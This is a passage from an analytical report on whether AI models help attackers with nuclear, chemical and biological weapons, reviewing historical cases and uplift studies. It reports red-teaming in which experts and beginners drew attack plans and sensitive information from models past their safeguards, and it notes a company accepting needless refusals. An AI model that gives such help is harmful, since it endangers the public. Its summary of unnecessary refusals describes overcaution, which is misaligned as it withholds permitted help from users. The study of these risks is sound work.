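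In the model's slow case, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years of the decade. The model uses a rate of 0.05 attempts a year, nine-tenths of which go undetected while concealment is clearly ahead, giving 0.045 undetected programmes a year. Over 3.7 years, that comes to about 0.17 programmes, which matches the published figure and converts to a 16 per cent chance of at least one. In the fast case, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the same calculation gives 0.40 programmes, or a 33 per cent chance.

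With usual detection and no tempted states, AI therefore affects the chance of an attack almost entirely by changing the date when concealment overtakes detection. Even if concealment led for the whole decade, the chance would be at most about 36 per cent. The 76 per cent figure depends on the extra assumption about tempted states, and Allison and Herzog say they chose those settings for plausibility rather than from precedent.

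The result also depends on the ceiling on concealment, which represents physical limits that no software can remove, such as how much material a plant can process. The ceiling is set at 120, and detection never scores above 59 without the moonshot, so concealment always wins in the end. A ceiling below 50 would have kept detection ahead at every speed of AI progress. The scarcity view depends on whether physical limits are that tight, and the looser limit used here is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

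The best result for the moonshot also depends on the ten-year cutoff. Under the model's equation, slow-growing concealment would overtake the improved detection about four months later unless governments upgraded detection again.

Allison and Herzog base their middle growth rate on Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and on the time between two generations of OpenAI models. They base their fast rate on the observation that some AI capabilities were doubling every seven months. Neither rate measures how well a state can hide an enrichment plant, which still needs buildings, equipment and power when the software improves.

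The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, doubts that states could easily absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Earlier programmes often struggled with complex equipment, weak institutions and a lack of tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because most countries will already have people who know how to work with it from ordinary commercial use. Their reply addresses the shortage of AI users better than the shortage of people who can run a nuclear plant.

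The exercise still makes a good case that the timing of better detection matters as much as its quality. Allison and Herzog call it a heuristic, an aid to thinking and not a forecast. Its percentages should not be used as estimates of risk, and they don't directly measure the threat from terrorists, because every attempt in the model is by a state. The model is indirectly relevant to terrorism because each new nuclear-armed state would have weapons and material that it could lose, and a terrorist group needs a state's help or failure.

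### A filter for nuclear questions

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a safeguard against nuclear misuse that it had developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. The safeguard is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

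Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two organisations worked together although each held information it could not share with the other. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could use. Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so it generated artificial ones for the test, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

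The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Since all its errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags two or three in every hundred harmless prompts could still make no mistakes on a sample of 80. Nearly all real users who ask about nuclear matters do so for ordinary reasons, so that error rate would produce far more false alarms than genuine ones.

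The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that had been prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic called this a success, but it published no figures for accuracy in real use and did not say what NNSA had found in a year of probing Claude's ability to help a weapons programme.

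Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, thinks the promise is "security theater". According to the institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Gault (2025) reported on the dispute for *Wired* in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

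This is a strong argument that Claude could not recite a tested design, but a weaker argument that it could not give any useful help. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no nuclear secrets either, yet they made substantial progress using public sources. Allison and Herzog also argue that models have begun to produce new scientific results, which would make the limits of their training data matter less. Still, the physicists had doctorates and access to a laboratory's computers, and a beginner relying on a chatbot would have much more trouble telling a sound answer from a wrong one.

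The other objection is that the classifier guards the wrong barrier, because it does nothing to protect fissile material. A determined group could also use an open-weight model that no company monitors. Both points are true, so nobody should treat the classifier as a major defence against nuclear terrorism.

A filter may be worth having anyway. Proof that a model can substantially help a weapons programme might come only after somebody has used one for that purpose, and the work with NNSA took more than a year, so a company that waited for proof would start late. A flagged conversation can also reveal what a user is trying to do, even if the model's answer would have been useless. Companies have to weigh these benefits against the obstruction of students and researchers, and the risk that the public mistakes a modest precaution for a solution. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. According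 to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), its partnership with NNSA was also about ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings.

### Attacks that need no bomb-building

Saboteurs have to reach a site or its systems, but they do not have to acquire fissile material. Case Lackner and Kara report that the experts saw some value for attackers in AI's ability to write computer code, mainly to support a physical attack or gather information. Models' computer skills have improved quickly, so this part of the experts' assessment may become outdated first. The evidence that AI could help a saboteur is informed opinion, about as strong as the evidence on theft because it comes from the same workshops.

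The argument that AI could help with radiological devices is weaker. Case Lackner and Kara excluded radioactive sources from their study, although they note that the question of getting past security also applies to them. The barriers to such a device are already fairly low, so there is less for AI to remove, but a little help might make more difference to whether an attempt succeeds.

Much of the harm from a radiological device comes from fear, which a false report can cause without a device. In October 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia accused the Ukrainians of preparing a dirty bomb. In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced, the political scientist Polina Sinovets argues that this disinformation campaign, which included deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI), risked a war between Russia and NATO. However, a nuclear-armed state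 ran the campaign, and no nuclear weapon was used.

If a small group similarly deceived a government into firing its own nuclear weapons, the group would not need material, a weapon design or a laboratory. The scarcity of nuclear material would therefore offer no protection, and the remaining barrier would be the government's ability to recognise the deception in time.

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) says that nearly any actor in a conflict could now generate realistic fake audio, video and text of the other side's leaders. An impostor has since imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to seek information from his counterparts, as Baig describes in *Deepfakes nuclear weapons*. That attempt had nothing to do with a nuclear crisis.

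A government would normally want more than a recording before launching nuclear weapons. Leaders can telephone one another and check satellites and radar, which a fake video does not affect. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Erin Dumbacher, who worries about the combination of convincing fakes and automated early-warning systems. A false warning and a false video that seemed to confirm each other would be harder to dismiss than either alone.

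The time available for checking is therefore crucial. At a February 2026 Federation of American Scientists meeting of more than 60 people who work on AI and nuclear weapons, one panellist pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because slow human channels give leaders a chance to reconsider. Bajema and Zarka report that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in systems for early warning and targeting. If those systems shorten the time leaders take to decide, a liar has to fool people for less time.

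People have aimed fakes at high officials, and false alarms have happened, but the last step, in which a non-state actor's deception leads to a nuclear launch, is hypothetical. Lin's three scenarios of AI-driven escalation, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published alongside Sinovets's article, are also hypothetical. A deceiver would have little control over the outcome, which makes deception a poor plan for a group with a definite aim, though not for someone who only wants destruction. Such a launch is probably very unlikely in peacetime and more likely in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, when leaders already expect an attack and have the least time to check.

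## Are biological and chemical attacks held back by the same kind of barrier?

Biological and chemical weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and many of the chemicals that worry governments also have ordinary industrial uses, so nobody can lock all the ingredients away. Laws and export controls make some of them hard to get, but on the usual view, the main barrier is the skill needed to use them.

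Biological and chemical attacks are therefore the main test of the uplift argument. If AI advice can bring mass killing within reach of ordinary actors, it will be with a weapon for which they mainly lack skill.

| Kind of attack | Main bottleneck | How much of it is knowledge | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material | Little | Tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths in a major city |
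| Radiological | Getting and handling a strong source | Little | Few deaths or none, but costly contamination |
| Chemical | Trained people and some controlled materials | A fair amount, much of it written down | From a handful of deaths to perhaps thousands |
| Biological | Practical skill and teamwork over several stages | Most of it, but much is tacit | From no deaths to millions, if the disease spreads between people |

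These are broad judgements, and nobody has measured the third column. People disagree most about the last row, because a lack of knowledge sounds easy for a chatbot to fix but may not be if the knowledge is tacit.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that made no progress toward nuclear weapons, also attempted both chemical and biological weapons. Its attempts are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same people made both with the same money within a few years.

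The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, and a second edition in 2012 added further analysis. Japan executed the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, and twelve of his followers in 2018, so they can no longer be interviewed. The political scientist Philipp Bleek worked on the early stages of the study and later summarised it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

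Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert, then said that only they would survive it, and finally decided to hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions on unconventional weapons.

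The biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread a toxin, and later anthrax bacteria, around places including the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and stayed well, and one who fell into a vat nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. Neighbours of one building complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult had attacked the Tokyo subway by other means.

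Asahara concluded from this record that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism, but he calls the failure overdetermined because other problems would probably have stopped Aum even if it had. William Rosenau's earlier study, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, likewise concluded that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than people often claim when they compare it with building a nuclear device.

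Aum's chemical programme worked well enough to kill people with the nerve agent sarin, which the group released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a press report republished by the Center for a New American Security, the think tank behind Danzig's study. For Tokyo alone, Zanders counts 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injured in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, while Tucker gives a dozen deaths and more than a thousand injured in *Toxic Terror*. The injury counts probably differ because many frightened people went to hospital without having been close enough to the gas to be hurt.

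Tucker adds that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people, which is a reason not to class every chemical attack as "mass destruction". But the cult rushed the attack because it expected a police raid, and a better-prepared one might have been far worse.

Danzig argues that the cult's chemical programme worked and its biological one did not because biology demands "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. The cult could also buy what it needed for its chemical work on the open market. Governments have tightened their controls since then, and the international treaty banning chemical weapons came into force in 1997.

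The contrast between biological and chemical attacks is one of degree. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) write in their review of AI in chemistry, *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, that chemistry too is believed to rely on a large amount of tacit knowledge. They mention that the season can affect laboratory conditions in ways that chemists discuss only in private, if at all. Danzig also qualifies his remark with "if you're appropriately trained", so his recipe is not one for ordinary actors.

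Poor management also hindered Aum. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, which kept the secret but wasted their time on jobs such as driving trucks. They also exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

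Both sides of the AI debate can use this history. Aum had money, years of time and members with science degrees, yet it did not cause a single biological casualty, which suggests the barrier was high. But a competent colleague would have noticed some of its blunders, and an AI system might now notice them too. So many things were wrong at once that one good answer would not have made the programme succeed. Aum would have needed repeated correction and people able to act on it, so the case bears more on Amodei's worry about months of assistance than on the worry about a chatbot reciting facts.

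### One insider with a laboratory

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After investigating for more than eight years, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

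If the FBI was right, Ivins had the right training and carried out a deadly anthrax attack alone, which Aum had failed to do with thousands of members. He needed no organisation or fortune, and he had no accomplices who might quarrel with him or inform on him. This is the best evidence for the expertise view, because it suggests that Aum lacked the expertise Ivins had.

But Ivins also had legitimate access to a government laboratory, with its equipment, safety measures and stock of dangerous organisms, which no chatbot can give a stranger. The case therefore supports a narrower claim, that skill and access together can replace money and staff, but it is weak evidence of what skill can do alone. Doubts about Ivins's guilt hardly change this, since critics of the FBI's case have mostly suspected other skilled people or programmes, and rarely an amateur.

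The letters are also weak evidence about mass casualties. They killed fewer people than the sarin did. The notes inside warned readers about the anthrax or told them to take an antibiotic, so the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

Bleek, writing about ten years after the letters, said these were the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread airborne biological weapons. Two cases are very little evidence for general conclusions, but at the time they alarmed many people into confident predictions. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, recalls in *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) that senior public figures and political scientists expected a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Adalja notes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) that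 a US commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would come by 2013.

No such biological attack happened. The forecasters may have underestimated the skill required or overestimated how many people wanted to carry out an attack.

### What documents leave out

Adalja, an infectious disease physician, admits he had often argued in lectures, as the commission did, that the science was getting easier and the organisms were everywhere. He was reviewing a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who challenges that account by examining what happened inside real weapons programmes. According to the publisher's summary of the book (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), *Barriers to Bioweapons*), such programmes were slow, expensive and seldom successful, however much governments spent on them.

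In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent it to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there had detailed written protocols, samples and the backing of a superpower, but they could not make it at first, and production took five years. The gaps in their knowledge closed only when a team from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. A similar transfer of a smallpox weapon also failed until its developers came in person.

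She takes two lessons from this. Written instructions leave out their authors' tacit knowledge, some of which is unconscious. They also describe only what worked in one laboratory, with its particular equipment and staff, so somebody has to adapt them for any other.

Knowledge that a team holds collectively is mostly lost when the team breaks up. Other knowledge lies in how an organisation arranges its work and lets people learn from one another. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that these management problems held back South Africa's programme and Aum's, as they had the American and Soviet ones. Secrecy makes the problems worse, because people hiding their work cannot talk freely, consult outsiders or watch one another work.

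Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, whose book Adalja credits with identifying the role of tacit knowledge, takes a similar view of AI. In *AI and bio-threat assessments*, she accepts that AI could become a concern for biological weapons but considers that possibility "distant". She complains that analysts look mostly at the technology and too little at the people using it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel have good evidence that documents alone don't give people the ability to make a weapon. It is less clear whether that evidence applies to small groups today. The Soviet government wanted a weapon it could produce reliably for a war, and a terrorist group might settle for less. The Soviet transfer also succeeded in the end, and it took place decades ago, when the people at Stepnogorsk had nobody to ask except the scientists who eventually travelled there.

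### Can attackers buy the skill?

Those who think the barrier is falling reply that biologists no longer need to learn many of the skills their predecessors did. Home pregnancy tests show how this happens. Until the 1960s, a doctor confirming a pregnancy might send a sample to a laboratory, where trained staff injected it into a live toad or frog and watched for a reaction. The makers of the modern test built that skill into a plastic stick, so the user doesn't need to learn any laboratory technique.

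Biology has gone through many changes of this kind. Companies sell kits for procedures that once took a student months to master, and carry out other procedures to order. Cloud laboratories let customers run experiments remotely on automated equipment, and Vogel notes that some people already worry about the misuse of these laboratories. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can operate laboratory equipment and specialised biological software, so a user may not need to learn how to use them.

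Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, all connected with the research organisation RAND, grant that some groups still can't get into the right laboratories, but say that "those barriers are falling apart" (quoted by Hiebert in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*). The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* is more cautious, suggesting that AI might not transform the threat but could still wear away the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

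Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have credited one innovation after another, including synthetic biology, the gene-editing technique CRISPR and now AI, with making biological weapons easy to produce. She argues that each innovation helps with one stage, usually the first, while a weapon needs every stage to work and to fit with the others. A kit does the standard job its maker designed it for, and no company sells one for making a weapon. The buyer still has to join the pieces together, and she thinks programmes fail at this step. Export controls make it harder, because a secret programme has to collect equipment from whoever will supply it, and the parts then don't suit one another.

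A group that buys services also gives up some secrecy, because it brings outsiders into the plot. A supplier may keep records, ask questions or refuse an order.

She argues that a beginner can't tell good AI advice from bad, and that even faultless advice is only more written instruction. The first point is hard to dispute when models make mistakes, but it weakens as mistakes become rarer. The second seems to overlook that a beginner can ask a model for help when something goes wrong, which a written protocol doesn't allow. Bengio and colleagues point out that some models can now give advice in real time by video and audio. This is closer to having a colleague in the room than to having a manual, although the model can't do the physical work. Tests with real people are needed to find out whether beginners can turn such advice into working experiments.

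On the whole, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more convincing about complete weapons than about the individual steps. Automation has made many steps easier, probably for attackers as well as for people with good intentions. But nobody has shown that this makes a complete weapon easier to build, and her history gives good reasons to doubt that the gains from each step simply add up. Lowering the skill needed for one stage also doesn't solve the management problems that wrecked Aum, unless it lets attackers work with fewer people.

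### Contagion

Most weapons do harm in proportion to how much is used. Twice as many bombs can destroy roughly twice as many buildings, and a poison hurts only the people it reaches. The same is true of anthrax, even though it is alive, because people hardly ever catch it from one another. A contagious disease can also harm people the attack never reached, because victims pass it on.

Epidemiologists describe this with a number, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If an outbreak starts with n cases, the number of new cases after k rounds of infection is roughly

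n × R^k

When R is below one, the outbreak dies out, and the harm is still proportional to the size of the attack. With R at 0.5, a release that infects a hundred people at the start leads to about two hundred cases in all, and one that infects two hundred leads to about four hundred.

When R is above one, that proportion no longer holds. With R at 2, a single case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round, and starting with ten cases instead of one only puts the outbreak three or four rounds ahead. The final toll then depends mainly on the disease, how many people are immune and how quickly everyone else responds, and hardly at all on how much the attacker released. Real outbreaks eventually stop doubling because people recover with some immunity or start avoiding each other. But the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths,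 directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021.

This is why many experts, including Amodei, put biology first. They rank by the worst case, which for biology could be thousands of times worse than anything a group like Aum could do with a chemical. They need not think a biological attack is the most likely kind. On the record so far, a chemical attack is more likely to kill someone, and Danzig's study judged chemical weapons more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

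Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters are less reassuring than they look, because neither involved a contagious agent. They don't show what an attack with one would require or how much harm it would do. The evidence for the worst outcomes comes from natural pandemics, because nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose.

An attacker cannot control where a contagious disease spreads. An article in War on the Rocks calls this the "boomerang" risk and says that it deters rational actors. It may be one reason the Soviet Union never used the enormous arsenal it built. Military usefulness and bureaucracy may also have mattered, and Cross and Carus (2025) weigh both alongside technology in their study of why states adopt biological weapons. A cult that expects to be the only survivor of the apocalypse has much less reason to fear a boomerang than a state with a population to protect, and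 so do the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

Not everyone accepts the priority given to pandemics. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes a warning that a safety system focused on the next pandemic could leave "the door wide open to other forms of terror". The warning has some merit. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluations of AI models have covered chemical risks less than biological ones, although Aum's chemical weapons killed 20 people and its biological weapons killed none.

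## How much help has AI given in tests?

Tests of how much AI helps with mass-casualty weapons, most of them in biology, appear to contradict one another because some measure how well a model answers questions and others measure whether it helps people do laboratory work. In 2025 an AI model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about virology. That summer, beginners with the best models of the day spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and no more of them finished the main tasks than beginners who had only the internet.

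| Kind of test | What researchers look at | What a strong result shows about an ordinary actor |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmark | Whether a model answers correctly | Good advice is available to someone who can ask for it |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether a specialist can get dangerous answers out of a model | The answers can come out, but a beginner might not get them or recognise them |
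| Planning exercise | Whether people write better plans with a model than without | AI improves the plan, which nobody then has to carry out |
| Hands-on trial | Whether people do practical work better with a model than without | AI adds practical ability, at least on the tasks in the trial |

Only tests that include people working without AI can measure uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. A fourfold gain on written questions and a 40 per cent gain at the laboratory bench measure different things.

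### Questions and answers

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped create in 2025. Each question describes a practical problem in a virus laboratory, and the candidate has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists answering questions in their own specialisms scored about 22 per cent on average, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they could not consult a colleague or a chatbot.

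This is good evidence that models can give some of the practical advice that once required a specialist. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because an expert wrote each question in the right terms and included the relevant facts. Someone whose experiment has failed must first notice what went wrong and describe it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* put questions like these to beginners, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information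 despite the models' safeguards.

The models often scored higher alone than when a beginner was using them. On tests like that, a beginner can score much higher by copying the model's answer, and the score doesn't show whether the beginner understood it or could act on it. The gap between the models' scores and the beginners' also means the beginners didn't use all the help available, so better users could get more. Only ten participants without a science background did the written questions, and only 47 others, who had scientific training and could program, did the computing tasks.

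### Experts as questioners

AI companies also hire specialists to test whether their models give dangerous answers, often before release. In April 2026 the New York Times described more than a dozen conversations that such specialists had shared with it (reprinted by The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that a model he was testing had set out a plan for an attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The AI company then added some safeguards, which he thought were insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared worrying answers from publicly available models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

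The three companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its own biologists had found that the answers Esvelt received were publicly available and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between producing "plausible-sounding text" and giving someone what they would need to act. She added that Anthropic accepts some unnecessary refusals as a result of its caution.

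The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven outside experts. One called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, and doubted that an amateur could do it. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI.

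Relman's account is the hardest to dismiss because the model apparently gave him information he hadn't asked for, which weakens the common argument that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. But Relman could recognise a good idea, which a beginner might not, and no beginner took part for comparison. Outsiders can't check the plan because the newspaper withheld the details for fear of inspiring an attack. The companies have a commercial reason to play down such findings, which is a reason to want independent tests, but their replies could still be right.

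In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) at RAND went further than most of these experts and concluded that models could already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. They had questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and judged the instructions accurate. They also think that other assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb.

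The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes manage without a teacher, but it comes from chemistry, where written recipes seem to be more useful than they are in biology. The larger problem is that Brent and McKelvey asked the questions and judged the answers themselves. They tested whether models can describe the work correctly to a biologist, then drew a conclusion about users who were not part of the test.

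### Plans on paper

Planning exercises test AI with human users. RAND published the best-known early one in January 2024, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Fifteen small teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts then scored how viable the plans were, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this big about 64 times in 100.

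RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. The study had so few teams that it could have detected only a large effect. RAND also warned that differences between the people in each team probably mattered much more than access to a model. A post about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted this limitation.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in the same period with 50 biologists and 50 students, and found small improvements that were not statistically significant. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody should treat either study as conclusive, and that both were more useful as guides to better research. The models in both studies are now about three years old.

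By 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic asked small groups to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with its models and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which compares earlier studies, reports that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With Opus 4, the average score rose from about 25% to 63%. These trials had only about eight to ten participants, so one unusually able person could move the average considerably. The improvement since RAND's exercise is probably real, given how much the models had advanced, but the two exercises used different tasks and scoring.

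Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reported a much larger trial in July 2026. They recruited 527 people with a little relevant education, mostly no more than part of a degree, and gave each a fictional attacker to impersonate. One group planned with only a search engine. A second planned with an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts then marked the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

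| Weapon in the exercise | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon, with AI | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling material) | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical row shows why answer quality is a poor measure of uplift. Experts often judged the model's instruction to be as good as a specialist teacher's, but the people who used the model did not produce materially better plans than people who used a search engine.

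The radiological result is some evidence against the view that AI has few obstacles left to remove from that kind of attack. But the participants only had to write about getting and handling a radioactive source, and actually doing this is what stops people. Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and says a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift.

The "no" results are also less reassuring than they look, because the test for material uplift was strict. A strict test helps a company avoid false alarms but makes a moderate effect easier to miss. An improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise. A model that helped just one of these groups would still get a "no". In chemistry, the model did seem to help people revise the operational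 side of their plans.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Very few studies have had people do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot too small for statistically significant results, and suggests that researchers should focus more on how AI helps than on whether a result is significant.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological subject, so "novice" here means someone with little laboratory experience, not necessarily someone new to biology.

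A computer randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course on using AI. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each sample.

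The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Hong and colleagues had decided beforehand to judge the models mainly by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

Some of the other results favoured the AI group. Its success rate was higher on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a gap just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant. People with AI also tended to get further into the tasks they failed to finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

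As the weeks passed, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model, which fits the idea that some practical skills are easier to copy from a demonstration than from a description. The models also made mistakes that beginners would have trouble catching, and often recommended the wrong materials for one task.

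### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the central tasks, so luck could easily have hidden a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters to AI multiplying them by about two and a half.

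Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, roughly 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a trial of this size would probably have detected that gap. At the actual rates, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

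The trial gives better evidence of how often beginners succeed than of how much AI changes that. Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which would be very unlikely if the true success rate for such people were above about 13 per cent. This is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virus-makers within two months, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

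The trial is much weaker evidence about exceptional people, and a catastrophe might need only one such person. Five people finished the central tasks with no AI and no teacher, which suggests that the skill barrier was high but not absolute. Growing cells was also much easier than expected, although many people assume that beginners need a mentor to learn it. On the other hand, the trial removed several barriers that an attacker would face. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, hide their work or join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

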